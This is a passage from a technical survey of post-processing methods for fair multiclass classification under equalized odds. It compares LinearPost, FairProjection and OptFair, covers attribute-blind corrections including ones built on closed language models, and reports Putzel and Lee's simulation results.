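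The linear program grows with both the sample size and the number of classes. For 10,000 people, 28 classes and two groups, it has 280,000 unknown probabilities and 3,136 fairness inequalities. The fitted rule has only 1,568 weights, of which 756 are free. But the weights suit only the balance of classes for which the designer fitted them. If a hospital later wanted to send more patients to the urgent queue, changing the adjusted scores by hand could undo the fairness, so Xian and Zhao advise fitting the correction again.

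### With two classes, the rule is a threshold for each group

Call the classes 0 and 1, so that f(0) = 1 − f(1). Only two combinations of the weights matter. One is u = w(1, 1) − w(0, 1), the net charge for predicting "yes" for someone who is truly positive. The other is v = w(1, 0) − w(0, 0), the net charge for predicting "yes" for someone who is truly negative. The adjusted score of class 1 is at least as high as that of class 0 when:

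(1 − u) × f(1) ≥ (1 + v) × f(0)

Substituting 1 − f(1) for f(0) gives a threshold, provided that 2 + v − u is positive:

f(1) ≥ (1 + v) / (2 + v − u)

Without a correction, the weights u and v are zero and the threshold is 0.5. If a group's true positive rate is too high and u is 0.2, the threshold rises to about 0.56. Each group has its own weights and so its own threshold, as in Hardt and colleagues' method. An implementation should follow the general rule, because Xian and Zhao's two-class threshold formulas have the signs of the weights reversed.

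*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2026) derives a rule of the same form for two classes under a wider range of fairness measures, including ratios. When the group is known, this rule also reduces to one constant threshold per group.

### Ties

Complementary slackness does not determine which class a person gets when two classes tie for the lowest cost. The optimal classifier may have to split such people between the classes in particular proportions, and the weights alone do not determine those proportions. Xian and Zhao therefore assume that, whatever the weights, almost everyone has a single lowest-cost class.

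Denis and colleagues assume that the differences between class scores vary continuously. This excludes cases where many people share the same score vector, since a fixed rule cannot assign them different classes. To make the assumption hold, they add a small random number to each score, as Xian and Zhao do.

For equalized odds with a known group, continuous scores are not enough to prevent ties. If w(i, i) = 1 for every class and all other weights are zero, every adjusted score is f(i) − f(i) = 0, so everyone in the group is tied between all the classes, however finely graded the scores are. These weights are realistic, since they are the solution for group A in the two-class example from the beginning, where A had a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, and B had 0.6 and 0.3.

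In that example, half of each group is positive, so the labels amount to scores. A member of A has a score of 0.8 after a "yes" and 0.2 after a "no". The optimal correction keeps a "yes" with probability 0.7 and changes a "no" to a "yes" with probability 0.2. Since both kinds of people have a chance of either outcome, both must be tied:

0.8 × (1 − u) = 0.2 × (1 + v)

0.2 × (1 − u) = 0.8 × (1 + v)

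The only solution is u = 1 and v = −1, which matches the weights above. The penalty for a correct prediction in group A cancels its value. If the groups are the same size, B's weights are the negatives of A's, so correct predictions in B count double, because A's rates have to match whatever rates B achieves.

The same thing can happen to only some of the classes. In the earlier three-class example, the correction gives every member of group A some chance of class 1 and some of class 2, whatever their original label. These two classes must therefore tie for all three score vectors that occur in the group. None of the three vectors is a weighted sum of the other two, so the classes tie at every point in the triangle.

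Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, derived a two-class rule that can leave a whole group tied. The rule flips the base classifier's prediction when a weighted sum of two "bias scores" exceeds 1. Each bias score measures how much the flip would change one of the gaps between the groups, divided by the model's confidence in its prediction. Their theorem assumes that people's pairs of bias scores are spread continuously over a plane. But when the group is known, each group's members lie on one straight line in that plane. If that line coincides with the rule's boundary, every member's weighted sum is exactly 1, so the whole group is tied.

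Chen and colleagues designed the rule for cases where the group is unknown. In a simulation of such a case with 1,200 people, the rule flipped some predictions at a tolerance of 0.15 but left them unchanged at the stricter tolerance of 0.01. So under equalized odds, no single number ranks people by how much their predictions contribute to unfairness.

### What the noise does

In their experiments, Xian and Zhao draw LinearPost's noise uniformly from a range of about ±0.0001, with a new draw for each class and each prediction. The noise enters the error risk but not the fairness risk, so no choice of weights can cancel it, and exact ties almost never occur. The noise adds at most the number of classes times half the range's upper limit to the error, or 0.00015 for three classes.

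Group A in the two-class example shows how the correction amplifies this noise when a group needs substantial randomness. The fitted weights come so close to cancelling the score that the noise, which was negligible beside it, becomes just as important. Written as a threshold rule, the correction for A is approximately:

predict "yes" if f(1) + amplified noise ≥ 0.57

The amplified noise ranges from about −1.01 to 1.01, roughly 10,000 times its original size. Adding it puts 70% of the people with a score of 0.8 and 20% of those with a score of 0.2 above the threshold, which are the probabilities the correction needs. The noise therefore works as the lottery, although the method introduces it to break ties.

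### An optimal rule without the continuity assumption

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, prove that a rule of this form is optimal without assuming that the scores are continuous. They assume only that some classifier meets the criterion exactly, which constant classifiers always do. They show that, for any tolerance above zero, some optimal fair classifier always gives each person a class with the highest adjusted score, and may choose at random when several classes tie.

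To find the weights, Zhang and colleagues minimise the average of people's highest adjusted scores plus a penalty, which is the tolerance times the sum of the absolute values of the fairness constraints' Lagrange multipliers. This function is convex, so any local minimum is a global one, but it has kinks where classes tie. At a kink, the function has a range of slopes, each corresponding to one way of splitting the tied people between classes. At the minimum, this range includes zero, and the corresponding split keeps every gap within the tolerance.

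Much of this already follows from complementary slackness, which holds whether or not there are ties. Zhang and colleagues add a proof that covers any distribution of scores, but they prove only that a suitable split exists, and their formula does not identify it. In the two-class example, everyone in group A remains tied for any permitted gap below 0.12. With a permitted gap of 0.05, the correction should keep 78% of A's positive predictions and change 12% of its negative ones to positive. The theorem allows these probabilities, but it also allows approving or refusing everyone in the group, so the designer must return to the fairness constraints to find the right probabilities.

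Yang and colleagues' two-class theorem is less precise on this point. Under the theorem, everyone who is exactly tied gets the same probability of a "yes", and that probability can be arbitrary. Any value would work without a fairness constraint, but no single value works in group A, because people with high scores need a different probability from people with low scores. Giving them all the same probability would make the classifier trivial for that group.

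When scores are finely graded, many splits can produce the same error rates. If a whole group is tied, these splits are also equally accurate, because accuracy depends only on the error rates and the mix of true classes. Hardt and colleagues' mixture of two thresholds randomizes decisions only for people with middling scores, Fairlearn's version randomizes them across the whole group, and LinearPost's noise makes the chance of a "yes" rise gradually with the score. The optimality theorems don't settle which method to use, although the choice determines whose decisions are random. Zhang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by adding a small reward for randomness to the objective, which gives every class a definite probability for each person.

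## Can the corrected model still output probabilities?

A corrected label is enough for a hospital that only has to choose a queue. Other users need a number for each class. A clinic may want to rank patients within the urgent queue, a lender may expect to change its cut-off later, and another program may take the model's probabilities as input. LinearPost's adjusted scores don't suit these uses well, because they may not sum to one and are used only to pick the class with the highest score.

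### The closest fair scores

FairProjection, a method from Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Adult and COMPAS*, looks for the fair scores that differ least from the base classifier's. Let f(i) be the base score for class i, as before, and h(i) the corrected score. One way to measure the difference is KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The problem is then:

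minimise the average over everyone of Σ over i of h(i) × log(h(i) / f(i))

subject to | P(i | j, a) / P(i | j) − 1 | ≤ α for all i, j and a

FairProjection's constraint is the ratio form of equalized odds described earlier. When the group is known, P(i | j, a) follows LinearPost's formula, with h(i) in place of π(i). P(i | j, a) is therefore the estimated average corrected score for class i among members of group a who truly belong to class j, so FairProjection equalises average scores. Alghamdi and colleagues define the predicted label as a random draw from the corrected scores, so the average score is also the rate at which people receive the label. The average score and this rate differ if the label is instead the highest-scoring class.

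The solution multiplies each base score by a positive factor and rescales the results to sum to one:

h(i) = f(i) × exp(−Σ over j of f(j) × w(i, j)) / (sum of these products over all classes)

Each group has its own weights w(i, j), which come from the Lagrange multipliers on the constraints. FairProjection turns the weighted sum into a factor, whereas LinearPost subtracts the same kind of sum from the score. For illustration, we can reuse the weights from the earlier worked example, w(1, 2) = 0.3 and w(2, 2) = −0.1, for the same person, whose scores were 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The factors are 0.90, 1.04 and 1, and the corrected scores are 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21.

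Other divergences give factors of a different form. With cross-entropy, which Alghamdi and colleagues also use, the corrected score is f(i) / (k + Σ over j of f(j) × w(i, j)), where k is set for each person so that the scores sum to one.

This multiplicative form comes from earlier work that assumed the data's distribution was known exactly. To fit the weights on a finite sample, Alghamdi and colleagues let the constraints give slightly, at a price, which guarantees a unique solution. They then use the alternating direction method of multipliers, an iterative algorithm that splits a large problem into small ones. Each round has three steps:

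1. For each person separately, update the logarithms of the factors (in the KL version), given the current multipliers.
2. Pool the results and solve one small quadratic problem for new multipliers.
3. For each person, record how far the factors from step 1 disagree with the new multipliers, and carry this correction into the next round.

Steps 1 and 3 can run in parallel for all individuals. On about 1.4 million Brazilian exam records with two classes, doing this on a graphics processor cut the fitting time from 25.3 minutes to 1.6 minutes.

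The distance to the solution shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so about log N rounds are enough for a sample of N people. Alghamdi and colleagues also prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the fitted multipliers bring the dual problem's objective for the whole population within a constant divided by δ√N of its best value. This guarantee does not directly bound the gap between groups on new data.

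### Fair averages do not guarantee fair labels

The two-class example from the beginning shows how far average scores and final labels can diverge. Group A has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, group B has 0.6 and 0.3, and half of each group is positive. Treat each label as a score equal to the share of people with that label who are truly positive. For groups of equal size and a tolerance close to zero, minimising the KL divergence gives these corrected scores:

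| | A, "yes" | A, "no" | B, "yes" | B, "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.667 | 0.364 |
| Corrected score | 0.621 | 0.376 | 0.767 | 0.278 |

The average corrected score is 0.572 among truly positive people and 0.425 among truly negative people, in both groups. But everyone the base classifier labeled "yes" still has a score above 0.5, and everyone it labeled "no" has a score below it. Choosing the more likely class for each person therefore reproduces the base classifier's labels, including the full gaps of 0.2 and 0.1. With finely graded scores, some people near the boundary would change class and the gaps might narrow, but the constraint doesn't guarantee this.

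Drawing labels at random from the corrected scores equalises the error rates but makes the classifier much less accurate. Accuracy is 0.57 in both groups, compared with 0.65 for the linear program that remixes labels. The projection stays close to the original scores, and a random draw from those is already inaccurate. In group A it would be right only 68% of the time, while the more likely class is right 80% of the time. Xian and Zhao argue more generally that minimising divergence may not maximise accuracy. They cite a proof that it instead optimises the Brier score, which measures how close predicted probabilities come to the actual outcomes.

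The corrected scores are also no longer calibrated. In A, 80% of the members with a corrected score of 0.621 are truly positive, compared with 67% of the members with a corrected score of 0.767 in B. Ranking everyone by corrected score would put these B members above these A members, although the B members are less likely to be positive.

If the groups have different shares of positives, some loss of calibration is unavoidable. Let p be a group's share of positives, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average scores of its truly positive and truly negative members. If the scores are calibrated, their average over the whole group is p, so:

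p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, which gives p × (1 − m₁) = (1 − p) × m₀

Two groups with different values of p can share the same m₁ and m₀ only if m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, which means perfect prediction. The corrected numbers still sum to one, but a downstream system that treats them as the chance of belonging to each class will be using incorrect probabilities.

### A softmax of the adjusted scores

Zhang and colleagues get probabilities in another way. Their method, OptFair, keeps accuracy as the objective and adds the small reward for randomness mentioned earlier:

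minimise (error rate) − τ × (entropy), subject to the fairness constraints

Entropy is the average over everyone of −Σ over i of h(i) × log h(i). It is zero if everybody receives one class for certain, and it reaches its maximum, log C, if all C classes are equally likely for everybody. The number τ, called the temperature, sets the size of the reward. The optimal classifier then gives class i with probability:

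h(i) = exp(adjusted score of class i / τ) / Σ over k of exp(adjusted score of class k / τ)

This function is called a softmax. The adjusted scores have the same form as in the unregularised rule, which picks the class with the highest one. In the earlier worked example, the person with scores of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 had adjusted scores of 0.345, 0.385 and 0.20. The table shows the probabilities the softmax produces from these adjusted scores if the weights stay fixed.

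| τ | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | τ × log 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.344 | 0.358 | 0.298 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.547 | 0.086 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.000 | 0.01 |

The last column gives the most accuracy that can be lost to the reward for randomness. The regularised classifier gives up accuracy only if τ times the gain in entropy is at least as large as the loss, and entropy can rise by at most log C. Its error rate is therefore at most τ log C above that of the best fair classifier. For three classes, this limit is about 1.1 at τ = 1, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1, but it is about one percentage point at τ = 0.01.

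FairProjection is a closely related method. Its KL objective equals the average of Σ over i of h(i) × (−log f(i)), minus the entropy, so it also favors randomness, with τ fixed at 1. Its penalty for choosing class i is −log f(i), while OptFair's is the probability of error, 1 − f(i). Fixing τ at 1 keeps FairProjection's output close to the base scores but makes random draws from that output inaccurate.

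Unlike FairProjection's probabilities, OptFair's are the chances that the classifier assigns each class. If the base scores are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 and no correction is necessary, FairProjection returns them unchanged, while OptFair at τ = 0.01 gives class 1 a probability above 0.9999. A clinician can learn almost nothing from that figure about how likely the patient is to belong to class 1.

To fit the multipliers, Zhang and colleagues minimise a convex function:

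average over everyone of τ × log(Σ over i of exp(adjusted score of class i / τ)) + tolerance × (sum of the multipliers' absolute values)

The logarithm is a smooth approximation of the highest adjusted score, so it removes the kinks that ties cause in the unregularised problem. Zhang and colleagues use proximal gradient descent. Each round moves every multiplier in proportion to the current gap in its constraint, then moves it towards zero by an amount proportional to the tolerance. A constraint whose final gap is below the tolerance has a final multiplier of zero.

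A low temperature can also loosen the bound on the error rate. Zhang and colleagues' bound contains τ log C and a second term, in which the errors from imperfect models and limited data are multiplied by a factor that grows as 1/τ. The two terms balance when τ is roughly the square root of those errors. The part of the bound that comes from sampling then falls only as the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many people. This may be more pessimistic than necessary, because Xian and Zhao's bounds for LinearPost, which has no temperature, contain no such term, although they depend on almost everyone having a single best class.

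Zhang and colleagues choose a small τ and describe the resulting classifier as nearly deterministic. This description is accurate for anyone whose top two adjusted scores differ by several times τ. In the table, with τ = 0.01, a difference of 0.04 gives the top class a probability of 98%.

Lowering τ does not make predictions deterministic for a group that needs randomization, such as A in the two-class example. The differences between A's adjusted scores shrink along with τ, so the probabilities of a "yes" stay near the 0.7 and 0.2 that the correction requires. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking the most probable class when a user wants a deterministic rule, and they accept that this may reduce accuracy or fairness somewhat. For A, taking the most probable class brings back the original labels, as before.

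### When the cut-off moves

A lender that wants to approve fewer people can raise its cut-off above 0.5. With FairProjection's scores from the two-class example, the result depends heavily on which cut-off the lender chooses.

| Cut-off | A: true and false positive rates | B: true and false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.3 |

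With a cut-off of 0.7 the lender refuses everyone in group A, and with a cut-off of 0.3 it approves all of them, although the average scores satisfy equalized odds exactly. For every cut-off to satisfy equalized odds, people with the same true label must have the same distribution of scores in each group, not just the same average.

Xian and Zhao identify an open problem in how to post-process a model into scores that stay fair when the cut-off moves and are also optimal, meaning that moving the cut-off gives the best available trade-offs between the classes' true positive rates. They point to two partial answers. Fair representation learning can produce such scores, but it requires retraining the model. Post-processing methods for fair regression can make the distributions match, but they minimise quantities such as squared error, which may not suit a classifier.

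A solution is easy to construct for the two-class example. We remix A's labels so that its error rates match B's, then give everyone with a final "yes" a score of 0.667 and everyone with a final "no" 0.364. Both groups now have the same distribution of scores for each true label, so every cut-off is fair. The scores are also calibrated, because half of each group is positive. No fair correction of these labels can do better at any cut-off, since B's labels set the limit. The drawback is that the scores of A's members depend partly on chance.

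With three classes, both groups may have to change to a set of error rates that neither had before. The best set can depend on how heavily each error is weighted, so scores built for one cut-off may be a poor compromise at another.

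## What if the person's group is unknown when the prediction is made?

Label remixing and the score-based rules described so far both use a person's group to correct that person's prediction, but the group is often missing. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, explain that American privacy law leads many holders of medical data to withhold patients' groups, and that others never record them. They cite a public competition to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Dozens of radiologists labeled the images, but the dataset did not include patients' age, sex or race. In other cases the decision maker knows the group but is not allowed to use it, because separate rules for each group can count as illegal discrimination.

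### Why remixing labels no longer works

Without the group, everyone with the same predicted label must face the same probabilities, so all groups share one mixing matrix. With two classes, the gap between the groups' corrected true positive rates is then:

t′(A) − t′(B) = (p₁ − p₀) × (t(A) − t(B))

The same formula holds for the false positive rates. The gaps disappear only if p₁ = p₀, which makes the classifier trivial. Shrinking the gaps without closing them is also a poor tradeoff, because it shrinks the difference between each group's true and false positive rates by the same factor.

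With three classes, a shared mixing matrix P makes the confusion matrices match only if P × (Z(A) − Z(B)) = 0. In the earlier triage example, the model labels more of group A's urgent patients "soon" and more of group B's "routine", so P must treat those two labels alike. Because of the errors for patients who are truly "soon", P must also treat "urgent" and "routine" alike. That leaves only trivial solutions, in which the output doesn't depend on the model's prediction. If the groups differed only in how often the model confused "soon" with "routine", the hospital could merge those two labels and still pick out urgent patients.

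The obvious remedy is to guess each person's group and remix the predictions as before. In the earlier two-class example, the correction gave both groups a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.30. Suppose the guess is wrong for a random 10% of each group. Group A's rates become 0.62 and 0.29, and group B's become 0.59 and 0.305. The gaps between the groups are then 0.03 and 0.015, compared with 0.2 and 0.1 before the correction.

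Guesses about a person's group are seldom wrong at random. Bharti and colleagues study two-class problems in which one dataset records groups and another records true labels, but none records both. The designer then can't calculate the true gaps in error rates between groups, but the data give an upper limit on them under a condition that the designer can check. Equalizing the error rates between guessed groups minimizes this limit if the two kinds of wrong guess are equally common, but generally not otherwise. In one simulation where the guess was wrong for only 4% of people, always in the same direction, this correction left a higher limit on the false positive gap than no correction.

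Their own linear program takes the imbalance into account. They tested it on chest X-rays, using a model that guessed the patient's sex and was wrong 2.3% of the time. The program lowered the upper bound on the gap in true positive rates from about 0.10 to 0.06. The ordinary correction left a smaller actual gap in that test, but a hospital without records of sex could not have known this.

Awasthi and colleagues analyse an easier problem, in which some people's groups are recorded incorrectly in the data used to fit the correction, but the decision maker knows each person's true group. If groups and labels are evenly balanced, and the errors are random and affect fewer than half of the recorded groups, the correction still narrows any existing gaps. This result helps an employer who has unreliable old records but can ask each new applicant their group, though not one who must decide without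 knowing the group.

### Estimating the group and the true class together

A guess also discards information, since it treats someone with a 51% chance of belonging to group A like someone with a 99% chance. Score-based methods can use the probability itself. Let g(a, j) be the estimated probability, given a person's features, that the person belongs to group a and truly belongs to class j. Xian and Zhao call the model that produces these estimates the group membership predictor. The corrected classifier's error rates are then:

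P(i | j, a) = (average of g(a, j) × π(i) over everyone) / (average of g(a, j) over everyone)

As before, π(i) is the probability that the corrected classifier puts the person in class i. The formula holds because π(i) depends only on the features, so among people with the same features, the prediction has nothing to do with group or true class. The rates are still weighted sums of the unknown probabilities, so LinearPost can solve the same kind of linear program. The adjusted score becomes:

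adjusted score of class i = f(i) − Σ over a and j of g(a, j) × w(i, j, a)

If the group is known, g(a, j) equals f(j) for the person's own group and zero for every other group, which gives the earlier rule. Zhang and colleagues write the attribute-blind rule in an equivalent form that is easier to picture, as an average of the adjusted scores the person would have in each group, weighted by the probability that the person belongs to that group.

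Take the person from the earlier worked example, with scores of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Under the weights used there, this person moves to class 2 as a member of group A and stays in class 1 as a member of group B. Suppose the group is unknown and, for illustration, that the weights stay the same. If r is the probability that the person is in A given that they truly belong to class 2, the adjusted scores are:

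class 1: 0.5025 − 0.1575 × r

class 2: 0.3325 + 0.0525 × r

The prediction is class 2 only if r is above about 0.81. Members of A whose features look typical of B therefore don't receive the correction, while members of B who look typical of A do. Yang and colleagues show that with two classes, a threshold that varies from person to person replaces each group's constant threshold.

The correction works only to the extent that the features help predict the group. But if the features give no information about the group among people with the same true class, every classifier that uses only those features already satisfies equalized odds.

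Demographic parity requires only the probability of each group, but equalized odds requires a joint estimate of group and true class, because the class is also unknown and may be related to the group. Suppose that, among people with certain features, half belong to group A and class 1 and the other half to group B and class 2. Separate estimates would give each group and each class a probability of 50%. Multiplying them would give each of the four combinations a probability of 25%, although two of them never occur.

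With five groups and five classes, the group membership predictor has 25 outputs, which sum to one. A designer can train one model to produce all of them, as Xian and Zhao did, and get the class scores by adding up the outputs for each class. Alternatively, the designer can split the task into two simpler ones, in either of two ways:

P(group, class | features) = P(class | features) × P(group | class, features)

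P(group, class | features) = P(group | features) × P(class | group, features)

The first way needs a model that takes the true class as an input and predicts the group. The true class is unknown at decision time, so the designer runs this model once for each possible class. The second way suits a hospital that already has a model that uses the group as an input. The hospital runs that model once for each possible group, and the only new model it has to train is one that predicts the group.

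All of these methods need some data with both groups and true classes to fit the models, so they cannot be used for a group that nobody has ever recorded. It is also unclear whether they satisfy a rule against using the group, because the software estimates everybody's race and changes some decisions as a result, even though the decision maker never looks it up. Bharti and colleagues acknowledge that predicting sensitive attributes could violate privacy or perpetuate discrimination, but they argue that ignoring the group is worse because a model can still learn it indirectly.

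### What errors in the estimates do

Xian and Zhao prove separate limits on the damage from errors in the class scores and in the group membership predictor. They measure errors in the class scores by adding up the absolute errors over all classes for each person and averaging the totals across people. These errors do not affect fairness, and they raise the corrected classifier's error rate above that of the best fair classifier by at most this average. For example, if each of five scores is off by 0.02, the error rate rises by at most 10 percentage points.

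This result is more reassuring for demographic parity than for equalized odds. It assumes an exact predictor of group membership, which under equalized odds also estimates the true class. Summing exact joint estimates over the groups would give exact class scores. In practice, a model with inaccurate class scores will usually have inaccurate joint estimates too.

Errors in the group membership predictor harm both fairness and accuracy. For each combination of group and class, Xian and Zhao divide the estimated and true probabilities by their averages over the population, then take the average absolute difference between the two. Let ε be the largest of these differences. The gap between groups can then be as large as α + ε, and the error rate can rise by up to:

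2 × ε / (α + ε)

When ε is much smaller than α, this is roughly 2ε/α, so halving the tolerance doubles the possible loss of accuracy. Small groups are especially vulnerable because of the division by the average. For a combination that makes up 1% of the population, an average error of 0.001 in the estimated probability can add as much as 0.2 to ε.

The limit on the error rate is often too loose to be useful, but Xian and Zhao construct an example that comes within a factor of four of it. A single yes-or-no feature determines the true label, so a perfect classifier exists. The two groups are the same size, and the criterion is demographic parity with a tolerance of 0.02. The feature is present in 51% of one group and 49% of the other, a gap of 0.02, so the perfect classifier already meets the criterion. But the group membership predictor implies shares of 52% and 48%, a gap of 0.04. To halve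 this apparent gap, the linear program has to make the predictions half as informative, for example by refusing half of the truly positive people. The error rate rises from zero to 25%.

The table shows the same construction for three tolerances, always with ε = 0.02 and a perfect classifier whose true gap equals the tolerance.

| Tolerance α | Upper limit on the gap | Upper limit on the rise in error rate | Rise in error rate in the example |
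|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The example does not directly apply to equalized odds, which a perfect classifier always satisfies. The upper limits cover both criteria, but Xian and Zhao do not show that enforcing equalized odds can reduce accuracy this much. In their experiments, accuracy fell faster at small tolerances. They attribute this partly to errors in the group membership predictor and partly to limited samples, and say it may also reflect an unavoidable tradeoff between fairness and accuracy.

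### When an imperfect estimate is good enough

The correction can be fair even if the group membership predictor is wrong about individuals, as long as its errors cancel out among people whom the correction cannot tell apart. These are people with the same class scores and the same estimates for every combination of group and class. If their estimate for "group A and class 2" is 0.3, then 30% of them must actually belong to group A and class 2, and likewise for every other combination. This property is a form of multicalibration.

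Suppose 1,000 people share the same outputs, including that 0.3. The true probability of being in group A and class 2 is 0.5 for 500 of them and 0.1 for the other 500. The estimate is wrong by 0.2 for each person, but the expected number in group A and class 2 is still 300, as the outputs imply. LinearPost uses only these outputs, so it treats all 1,000 people alike. If it puts them in class 1, the expected number of class 2 members of A who are misclassified as class 1 rises by 300, which is the number used in the linear program. The same is true of every set of people with identical outputs, so the error rates in the linear program are the true ones.

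The correction may still lose accuracy. A better predictor would separate the two halves of the 1,000, so the correction could close the gap by changing fewer predictions.

Calibrating each output separately is not enough. The 0.3 might be right on average for everyone who receives it, but too high for those with a high class 1 score and too low for the rest. The correction treats these two sets of people differently, so the errors no longer cancel. The full condition is also hard to check with 25 outputs, because few people share the same combination of values.

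Xian and Zhao used standard calibration methods that adjust one output at a time, so their experiments only approximate the condition. They compared LinearPost with and without calibration on five attribute-blind tasks. One task had five racial groups and five income classes, and another had two sexes and 28 occupations. Calibration often made the corrected classifier fairer, more accurate or both, but the gains were not consistent across datasets, models and criteria. These results modestly support the theory, and a designer should still measure the gaps on labeled data after calibrating.

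They also compared attribute-blind models with models that were given the group, without calibrating either. The models given the group were generally more accurate and, before correction, less fair. After correction, they had smaller gaps in most cases, as one would expect when the group does not have to be estimated.

### Correcting a closed language model

Some of the most capable language models are available only as a service, so users cannot retrain them or see their internal workings. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* shows that an attribute-blind correction is still possible if the service reveals the probability the model assigns to each answer. The researchers turn each person's record into text, ask the model multiple-choice questions about it, and use the probabilities of the answers as scores.

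For income prediction, the model first predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. It then predicts the person's sex or race twice, once assuming the income is above $50,000 and once assuming it is not. Income is the class and sex or race is the group, so these predictions give the first of the two factorings above. If the group were known, the first prediction would be enough.

The researchers simplified this for BiasBios, the occupation dataset. Asking about sex once for each of 28 occupations would take many queries, and pronouns often reveal the person's sex. The researchers therefore asked one question about occupation and one about sex, and treated the answers as independent given the biography. GPT-4o, the only closed model in the study, returned probabilities for at most 20 possible answers, so they gave each missing occupation a probability close to zero.

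A language model's probabilities may not match the population in question, so the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to convert its answers into calibrated probabilities for each combination of group and class. They then applied LinearPost or one of two training-time methods to these probabilities, leaving the language model unchanged.

They tested GPT-4o and three open models (Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Gemma 3) on five datasets. The table's last column gives the largest difference between groups in any confusion matrix entry for the most accurate classifier built from a language model.

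| Dataset | Classes | Groups | People used for fitting | Questions per person | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 2 | 2 sexes | 2,000 | 3 | 0.083 |
| ACSIncome (income) | 2 | 5 races | 10,000 | 3 | 0.315 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 2 | 2 races | 2,000 | 3 | 0.218 |
| BiasBios (occupation) | 28 | 2 sexes | 20,000 | 2 | 0.490 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 2 | 5 religions mentioned | 20,000 | 6 | Not measured |

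The researchers compared methods using a score that covers the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The score is 0 for a classifier that always predicts the most common class and 1 for a perfectly accurate and fair one. The corrections generally scored higher than simply mixing an uncorrected classifier with a constant one, and more capable language models tended to have higher scores.

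With the open models, the researchers could also fit fair classifiers to the model's embeddings, the long lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. The answer probabilities gave better trade-offs than the embeddings, and sometimes better ones than the original data tables, probably because they are more compact. On Adult, each person has four answer probabilities, compared with 97 columns in the prepared table and 4,096 numbers in the smaller Llama model's embedding.

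That advantage depends on having little data. The researchers fitted on between 100 and 20,000 people from Adult. Answer probabilities did best below about 1,000 people, the original table in the middle of the range, and embeddings at the top. Answer probabilities give only four numbers per person, which leaves out information that could help with a larger sample.

The researchers also repeated the experiments without the questions about the group. The results were worse in nearly all cases, with exceptions on COMPAS, BiasBios and CivilComments. On COMPAS, the model's answers identified race with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two groups) of only 66%, where guessing would give 50%. On BiasBios, the 28 occupation probabilities alone identified sex with a balanced accuracy of 88%, compared with 99.6% when the question about sex was included. Asking about the group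 therefore helps most when the model can infer the group and the class scores do not already indicate it.

The study provides little evidence about full equalized odds with many classes. BiasBios is its only dataset with more than two classes, and there LinearPost matched only the true positive rates, which replaces 756 equalities with 28. In Xian and Zhao's earlier experiments on about 55,000 biographies, solving the linear program took 41 seconds for multiclass equal opportunity and 47 minutes for equalized odds. The closed-model study required many such solutions, with 15 tolerances and five random seeds for each combination of language model and type of input. An organisation that needs a single corrected classifier could spend 47 minutes to match the full matrix, which would also control which wrong occupation people receive.

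## What did remixing labels cost, and did fairness hold on new data?

Putzel and Lee tested label remixing on simulated classifiers and four real datasets. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* lists their method among the first for multiclass problems and reports that DEMV, a later method that alters the training data instead, has outperformed existing multiclass methods. Putzel and Lee's experiments therefore don't represent the state of the art, but they are the most detailed record of what remixing does to real predictions.

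### Simulated classifiers

Putzel and Lee generated 117 datasets, each with 1,000 people and three classes. Of the datasets, 27 had two protected groups and 90 had three. They varied in how rare some classes were, how small the minority groups were and how much worse the base classifier did for those groups. The mildest bias was a 10% difference in the average rate of correct prediction, and the most severe left a minority group's predictions close to chance. Every group had the same mix of true classes. They solved the linear program eight times for each dataset, once for each combination of two objectives and four fairness criteria, which gave 936 corrections.

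They then used a regression to estimate how each setting affected accuracy, as a proportion of the base classifier's accuracy. They did the same for the mean rate of correct prediction, which averages each class's rate so that rare and common classes count equally. The table gives the main estimates for three groups. An entry of −0.18 means that the setting lowered the measure by a further 18% of the base classifier's value.

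| Setting | Compared with | Accuracy | Mean rate of correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bias against one group | Mild bias against one group | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Severe bias against two groups | Mild bias against one group | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Medium bias against one group | Mild bias against one group | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Two very small groups | Groups of equal size | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Two rare classes | Equally common classes | +0.07 | −0.18 |
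| Weighted objective | Unweighted objective | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| Demographic parity | Classwise equalized odds | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| Multiclass equal opportunity | Classwise equalized odds | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Term-by-term equalized odds | Classwise equalized odds | +0.08 | +0.02 |

Severe bias in the base classifier reduced accuracy more than any other feature of the data. The estimated effect was slightly larger with two groups, at −0.20. This fits the limit described earlier, since a group with nearly random labels lowers accuracy for every group.

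Rare classes raised accuracy but sharply lowered the mean rate of correct prediction. The same thing happened in the earlier example, where the unweighted program stopped predicting the rare class. In the simulations, the unweighted program dropped at least one class in 30% of its corrections, while the weighted program did so in 0.2%, which would be one correction out of 468. These percentages don't include classifiers that still predict every class but ignore their input. Putzel and Lee add that very unbalanced classes or severe bias often made the corrected classifier useless.

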